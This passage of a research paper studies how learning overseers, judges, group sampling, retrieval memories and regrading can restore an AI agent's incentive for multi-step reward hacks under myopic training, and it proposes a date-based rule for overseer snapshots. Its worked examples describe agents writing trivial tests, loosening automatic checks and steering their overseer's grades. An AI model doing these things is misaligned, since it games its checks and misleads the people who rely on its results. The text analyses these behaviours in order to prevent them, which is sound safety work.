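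In the invented task with a preparatory step, suppose the log contains ten preparations, and by luck the agent finished the hack after two of them. The overseer then values preparing at 1.04, above the normal route, although the agent's real chance of finishing is 5%. The agent now prepares more often and gets more practice at what comes next. If its chance of finishing has risen only to 10% by the time she retrains, her estimate from the larger log falls to 0.92 and the agent returns to the normal route. If its chance has risen to 20%, her estimate stays at 1.04 and is now correct, although the agent has only followed its grades.

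Infrequent updates make this particular accident worse, because new data take longer to correct her.

### Predictions that change their own data

Statistical research on *performative prediction* studies similar feedback. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a customer more interest, which makes default more likely. When such feedback shifts the data, developers usually retrain. If θ_t is the current model, each round of retraining chooses

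θ_(t+1) = the model with the lowest expected loss on the data that θ_t produces

A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns the same model, which is then the best predictor of the data that its own use produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the forecaster says the chance of heads is 0.5 + θX, and the true chance is 0.5 + μX + εθX. Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. With the illustrative values μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives θ = 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and settles at μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. When X is +1, the forecaster then gives heads a 64.3% chance, which matches the true chance.

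The optimal forecaster has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. It predicts 75% when the true chance is 67.5%, but its average squared error is 0.225, lower than the stable forecaster's 0.230, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. Retraining doesn't reach this optimum, because each round fits the existing data without accounting for how the next forecast will change the coin. The stable forecaster's θ has moved away from 0.1, the right value for a coin that forecasts don't affect, even though retraining gave it no incentive to influence the coin. Minimising loss on the data a forecaster itself produces does create that incentive.

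*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) makes the same distinction. It describes retraining as a way to make predictions track outcomes without rewarding influence over those outcomes, and says the resulting systems are probably safer. But if there are several stable points, the starting point and the details of the procedure determine which one training reaches.

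### What a stable overseer may have learned

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is sufficiently smooth and curved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the coin example, each round leaves 30% of the remaining distance to that point. When the response is abrupt, retraining may never converge. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. An agent can respond abruptly to its overseer, because a small change in her grades can change which action ranks first, and a strongly optimised agent will then switch completely to the new top action.

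The theorem also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data. An agent that has practised a hack will respond differently when it receives the same grades again, so the guarantee does not directly apply. A survey with the same short title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions in which the data also depend on time, but these too require limits on how strongly the data depend on the model.

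The two-route task has two stable points, where retraining changes nothing. In one, the agent never prepares, so the overseer gets no new data about preparing and keeps her low grade. In the other, the agent always prepares and finishes the hack, and she correctly values preparing at 2. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable points can be arbitrarily far from optimal even by the predictor's own measure of loss. At the second stable point here, the overseer's predictions are perfect, but the agent still behaves in the way the designers wanted to prevent.

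*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites findings that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise this kind of loop, in which a model learns from its own effects. But a small amount of such data may not prevent the hack. Suppose the overseer also learns from people who rarely finish the hack, so that preparing is worth only 0.824 in their episodes. Once the agent always finishes the hack, people must supply more than 85% of the preparations in her data to keep her average estimate below 1.

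### Telling drift from an incentive

Rising approval over several months could come from drift, selection, or an agent trying to influence its overseer. Krueger and colleagues' test can distinguish some of these causes because cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward. They also ran versions in which cooperating left immediate reward unchanged or raised it. When cooperating raises immediate reward, a purely myopic agent cooperates too, so cooperation doesn't show whether future rewards influence the agent.

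A similar test for a learning overseer could offer the agent a step that lowers its current grade by a known amount and makes the retrained overseer more generous. In a control condition, the step would lower the grade by the same amount, but the overseer would not learn from it. Drift alone gives the agent no reason to accept a lower grade, so if the agent takes the step more often when the overseer learns, something is rewarding or motivating it to influence the overseer. Repeating the test without selection between runs, and with estimates that never mix grades from different snapshots, would help show whether the cause is the training procedure or the agent's own goals.

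## Cases that fall between past episodes and the current trajectory

An overseer who waits for a run's result before grading it is easy to distinguish from one who has studied logs of past runs. Many training systems for language model agents fall between the two, with judges that read part of the current run, compare it with parallel runs, or look up similar past runs. This section's verdicts on these cases are inferences from published descriptions, since nobody appears to have tested them for multi-step hacks under myopic training.

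### The next screen and the steps before it

When an agent operates a computer, the smallest addition to what an overseer sees is the screen that the agent's action produces. In a comment on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah recommended showing the overseer this screen. Doing so passes both tests, because the trajectory-level test already allows an action's immediate result, and the agent's later behaviour cannot affect a screen that appears before it acts again.

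In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train agents on this kind of evidence. A judge model receives an action and what came next, such as a user's reply, a program's output or a changed screen, and votes +1, 0 or −1 on the action several times. For example, a user asking the same question again counts against the answer, and a passing test counts in favour of the code.

A judge can also work from a prediction of the next screen. In *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026), one model describes what a phone will probably show after a proposed tap. A second model uses that description to score the tap, taking into account how trustworthy the prediction seems. The predictor could learn from thousands of the agent's own episodes without creating policy-level dependence, because a tap's immediate effect on the phone, unlike the final result, doesn't depend on what the agent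 does afterwards.

However, "immediate" can cover a long time. If the agent hires a contractor and next hears from him when the advertising campaign is over, the next state contains a month of consequences. Both tests still show no dependence, because the agent took no further action, but it now has an incentive to pick a contractor who gets good numbers by bad means, a single-step hack whose effects extend as far as those of a multi-step one. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps safely smaller than any that could do unacceptable harm, and give a turn of dialogue and a single web request as examples of natural steps.

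The overseer may also see the results of *earlier* steps in the same run. Both tests hold the history fixed, and an action cannot change what came before it. In *LiteGUI* (2026), for example, the judge reads the user's instruction, the past screenshots, the agent's previous outputs and a proposed plan. If the latest screenshot shows that the agent is stuck and the plan ignores this, the judge must give a score below 0.5. The proposed actions are not carried out to compute the reward, and the judge is not told whether the task succeeded. The paper describes the score as a local substitute for plan quality, not an estimate of long-term return.

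Knowing the history can lead an overseer to approve the last step of a hack. Once ten trivial tests are in place, a program that passes them may look like reasonable progress. Under one-step training, though, her approval reinforces only writing the program, not writing the tests.

Other judges read to the end of the run. In *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), a language model sees every action and screen of a finished run on a phone, then rates each action +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it pushed the task off course. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) prompts its critic to evaluate each step independently and then to use later steps only for a limited purpose. Both arrangements allow trajectory-level dependence, because a different ending could change the rating of an early step even if the judge's weights haven't changed for months.

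Wang and colleagues also use endings when they train agents on terminal, screen, software and tool-use tasks. There the reward for a step is

o + (average of the judge's votes on the step)

where o is the outcome of the whole run. The sum has the same form as MONA's immediate reward plus approval, but o gives it trajectory-level dependence. There is an obvious reason to use it: compared with training on outcomes alone, the combined reward raised measured performance from 0.19 to 0.25 on tool use and from 0.31 to 0.33 on screen tasks.

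### Other attempts at the same prompt

Developers often train language models by *group sampling*, in which the model makes several attempts at the same prompt and training compares them. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, every step of attempt i receives the score

(R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

where R_i is the total reward of that attempt. The other attempts mainly supply the standard of comparison. If attempt i had ended differently, the score of its first step would have changed, so this is trajectory-level dependence.

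Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, add a finer comparison. They find states that recur across the attempts and compare the discounted rewards that followed each action taken there. In their example, an agent in a simulated shop picks the wrong item from a page of search results, goes back, picks the right one and succeeds. In another attempt, it clicks "Next page" from the same results and never finds the product. The method ranks the right item first, the wrong item second and "Next page" last, with the wrong item ahead of "Next page" only because the agent later corrected itself.

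This method outperformed GRPO by more than 12% on the household game ALFWorld and by more than 9% on the shopping task. It is still in use, and *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) also describes grouping steps by identical state.

Feng and colleagues mention a *leave-one-out* variant, which sounds as though a run's own result drops out. It drops out only of the average with which the run is compared. An overseer could go further and grade each step purely by the other attempts that made the same choice. Here are four invented attempts at the programming task:

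| Attempt | Tests | Pass rate | Grade from its own result | Grade from the other attempt with similar tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Trivial | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Trivial | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Thorough | 40% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Thorough | 100% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

In the last column, attempt 3's grade no longer depends on how attempt 3 ends, so there is no trajectory-level dependence. Leaving out a run's own result only means that luck in that result affects other attempts' grades instead. Trivial tests still average 1.0 and thorough tests 0.7 in both columns, and training favours trivial tests either way.

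The policy-level dependence is also as strong as it can be, because the other attempts come from the current version of the agent. This overseer therefore keeps up with the agent's new habits, unlike one who retrains once a month. Unlike in a frozen rollout, the graded action did not cause the other attempts. But if the attempts are independent and the agent made the same choice in the same state in each, their average result estimates the action value, so the expected update is the same as in ordinary RL.

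Published methods mix information from past episodes and the current trajectory in varying proportions. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises Feng and colleagues' step scores as sensitive to small or unbalanced groups. *BLPO* (2026) gives equivalent actions in the same context the same score, the average of their returns. If n such actions occur once each in different runs, a run's own result makes up 1/n of its average, which is half with two runs and 2% with 50. With 50 runs, the score hardly depends on the run's own result, but the average is a better estimate of the action's value, so it rewards a profitable hack more reliably.

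### Similar cases from a memory

Exact repeats are rare outside games, so some systems retrieve similar cases instead. *Memento* (2025) keeps a growing bank of an agent's past successes and failures, and the agent uses those nearest to the current state to plan. An overseer could use the same kind of bank to grade.

She might compute her approval as a weighted average,

approval(s, a) = Σ w_j·G_j / Σ w_j

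where G_j is the return that followed past case j, and w_j is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger the more the case resembles the current step.

Suppose the agent submits ten copies of one trivial test, and the bank holds 100 earlier test sets. Four are nearly identical to the agent's, and the programs written after them passed 100% of their tests. Another 16 are thin but varied, and the programs written after them averaged 80%. For the remaining 80, the average was 65%. Suppose also that the current run happens to end with a program that crashes and passes no tests. The table shows the approval as the weighting narrows, with and without that result.

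| Weights for the 4, 16 and 80 cases | Approval from past cases | Approval with this run's result added at weight 1 | This run's share of the total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1% |
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 5% |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 20% |

With equal weights, every set of tests gets 0.69 from past cases, so the overseer has no preference among them. As the weighting narrows, her approval approaches the average result of this exact choice, which is the action value. If she includes the run's own result, its share of the weight also grows. If the bank had no near-identical cases, that result would get all the weight in the last row, and her approval would be based entirely on hindsight.

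Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the first limit in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent stores states, actions and the returns that followed. In a new state, it averages the returns for each action across the nearest stored cases where it took that action, then becomes more likely to choose actions with higher averages. On a set of realistic web tasks, this raised a Gemini model's success rate from 36% to about 47% without changing the model's weights.

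The proof splits the error in the average into three parts, which arise because the retrieved states differ from the current one, the agent's policy has changed since it produced them, and each return includes some luck. The first part shrinks as the retrieved states get closer to the current one, provided that similar states have similar values. The second shrinks if the policy changes slowly enough. The third has variance of at most σ²/k, where σ² bounds the variance of a single return and k is the number of retrieved cases with the same action. The average therefore converges on the current action value if the memory grows so that k rises while the neighbourhood narrows. In a small memory, narrowing the search eventually leaves only one or two cases, whose returns may be high or low by luck.

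Li and colleagues use the average to guide the agent, but an overseer could use the same calculation to grade it. Her grades would have no trajectory-level dependence as long as the bank of cases leaves out the current run, though they would have policy-level dependence if the agent produced those cases.

Whether the overseer's approval is safe depends on which results are stored from past episodes, not just on how narrowly she weights those episodes by similarity to the current trajectory. A narrower search makes her favor trivial tests more if the stored results are pass rates, but it would make her stricter about them if the results were audited.

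The features the similarity measure ignores can matter more. In the loan task, a measure that ignored nationality would block the hack, much as a lesson stated in general terms would. Li and colleagues simplify states for a different reason. They strip identifiers from web addresses so that the pages for editing customer 123 and customer 456 count as the same kind of page.

*Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025) builds on a 2016 method called episodic control and stores the *highest* return seen after each state and action, rather than an average. If an overseer used that rule in the two-route task, a single finished hack would raise her value for preparing from 0.8 to 2, although the average at that stage is only 0.86.

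### Grading stored steps again

Many systems train repeatedly on stored steps while the model that grades those steps keeps changing. Developers often regrade every stored step to avoid mixing grades from different versions of the model. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) does this whenever its reward model changes. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls regrading a core feature of four earlier methods and reports worse performance when the rewards of some poor-quality stored steps stayed fixed.

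Those systems learn their reward models from preferences between pieces of behaviour, and they don't train myopically. If the overseer learned from measured results, regrading would let each run's outcome affect the grades of its own early steps.

In the two-route task, the overseer learns to value preparing at 1.04 from a log with ten preparations and two finished hacks. If one of those two runs had ended in honest work instead, she would have learned a value of 0.92. When she regrades the preparatory step of that run, the grade therefore depends on how the run ended. The normal route gets 1, so this one ending determines which action training reinforces. With 1,000 preparations in the log, a single ending would move the grade by about 0.001. The trajectory-level dependence is then too small to matter, but the policy-level dependence remains.

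Keeping each step's original grade avoids the problem. If designers need fresh grades for old steps, they can split the stored episodes in half, train one overseer on each half, and have each overseer grade the half it did not learn from, which statisticians call cross-fitting. No episode's ending then influences its own grades, as long as the episodes don't affect one another, though both halves still reflect the agent's habits.

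### Work that runs for weeks

Information from past episodes is easy to separate from information about a trajectory's own outcomes only when episodes end. For example, an agent might maintain a company's software for six weeks and keep notes for itself. On day 3 it loosens an automatic check. By day 10 more builds are passing. On day 12 the overseer retrains on the pass rates, and on day 13 the agent proposes loosening a second check.

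The day-10 results are already part of the history when she grades the day-13 proposal, so that grade has no trajectory-level dependence. She has still learned that loosening checks precedes good results, and she may approve the proposal for that reason. If she used the same results to regrade the day-3 step, they would be own-outcome information, because they came after that step.

The policy-level test is harder to apply to a single long run. The test changes the agent's past behaviour in the overseer's training data while holding fixed the history of the step under review, but in a single run both record the same events. An experimenter with an AI overseer can still separate them by retraining one copy on an altered log and another on the real log, then showing both copies the real history. If their grades differ, what the overseer learned from the agent's past behaviour has affected its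 grading, separately from the history it was shown.

Long runs also remove the protection that ordinary RL gets from crediting each episode separately. Without episode boundaries, the day-3 action can get credit for generous grades on day 13, though one-step credit still prevents this.

Regrading day 3 with the day-10 results may not be harmless, even if designers declare every working day a separate episode. The day-3 action helped to cause those results, and the agent's notes may have carried a plan from one day to the next.

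No published system among those considered here trains on runs of several weeks, but *OpenClaw-RL* comes close in some respects. It trains a personal assistant continuously from live use, with the user's own device as the environment. In the experiments, simulated students, teaching assistants and teachers gave the assistant one task per session, and training updated the model after every 16 samples. When all three users shared a model, it took about ten sessions on average to learn a user's preferences. The system labels every request with its session, which marks the boundaries, but the model changes between sessions and a real user's files would normally persist. Requests that organise the agent's memory produce no training data, so no grade applies directly to what it writes there.

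| What the overseer uses | Trajectory-level dependence | Policy-level dependence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The immediate next state | No | No | Acceptable if steps are small |
| Results of earlier steps in the same run | No | No | Acceptable with one-step credit |
| The whole finished run | Yes | Yes | Restores the incentive for multi-step hacks |
| Group sampling that includes the run's own result | Yes | Yes | Amounts to ordinary RL if the result is the grade |
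| Only other attempts at the same prompt | No | Yes, without delay | Same average effect as ordinary RL when the choices match |
| Similar past cases | No, if the bank omits the current run | Yes, if the agent produced them | Depends on the recorded results and the similarity measure |
| Stored steps, regraded after she learned their endings | Yes | Yes | Keep the original grades or use cross-fitting |
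| Earlier results in a run of several weeks, used to grade new steps | No | Yes, if she retrained on them | As risky as retraining between episodes |

### A rule that designers can check by date

Only an overseer snapshot fixed before a step's results existed may grade that step. This rule alone excludes the cases where a grade depends on the results of the trajectory being graded, and it doesn't require episode boundaries.

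The snapshot must cover everything the overseer brings to the task, including her weights, her notes and her bank of cases, because an overseer with frozen weights still learns whenever the bank grows. The record she reads must also stop before the agent's next action. Without this second condition, the phone judge that reads finished runs would qualify, since its weights predate all of those runs. "Results" here includes the results of any rollout from the graded step.

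A program can check this from a log that records three times for each step: when the newest information in the snapshot dates from, when the last event in the record she read happened, and when the agent took its next action. The first two must come before the third, and the log must also show that nobody ran the step forward to help her grade it. If designers let her see the immediate next state, the record can include that state but nothing later.

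The grader can score a step at any time, because the rule only limits how recent her information can be. Wang and colleagues' judge scores one response while the agent is already working on the next request, which is fine when the judge receives only the action and the next state. A research team could spend a month grading one step, but its members must not have heard how the run went, which may be difficult to arrange in a small company.

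If designers follow the rule, nothing later in the run can change the grade, because everything that determines the grade already exists. Theorem 3.1 then applies within the run, given one-step credit. The rule is stricter than this guarantee requires. For instance, it forbids cross-fitting, even though cross-fitted grades don't depend on a run's own ending. But dates are easier to verify than a complete list of which episodes influenced which overseer.

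Outcomes can also influence training through the developers' choice of which steps to train on. Suppose developers follow the grading rule but discard every run whose program fails. In the programming task, thorough tests received 0.095 at step one and trivial tests 0.09. If 70% of runs with thorough tests are kept and all runs with trivial tests are, the average credit becomes 0.095 × 0.7 = 0.0665 for thorough tests and 0.09 for trivial ones. Training then favours trivial tests, although no grade has changed. To prevent this, developers have to choose and weight steps without looking at how the runs ended.

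The rule also fully allows policy-level dependence. An overseer can retrain every night on that day's pass rates and still satisfy it. She can also wait for other attempts at a prompt to finish before the agent starts the attempt she will grade. Either way, she can learn to reward the first step of a hack. The dates in the log show only when she learned something, so designers still need to examine what she learned and which results it came from.
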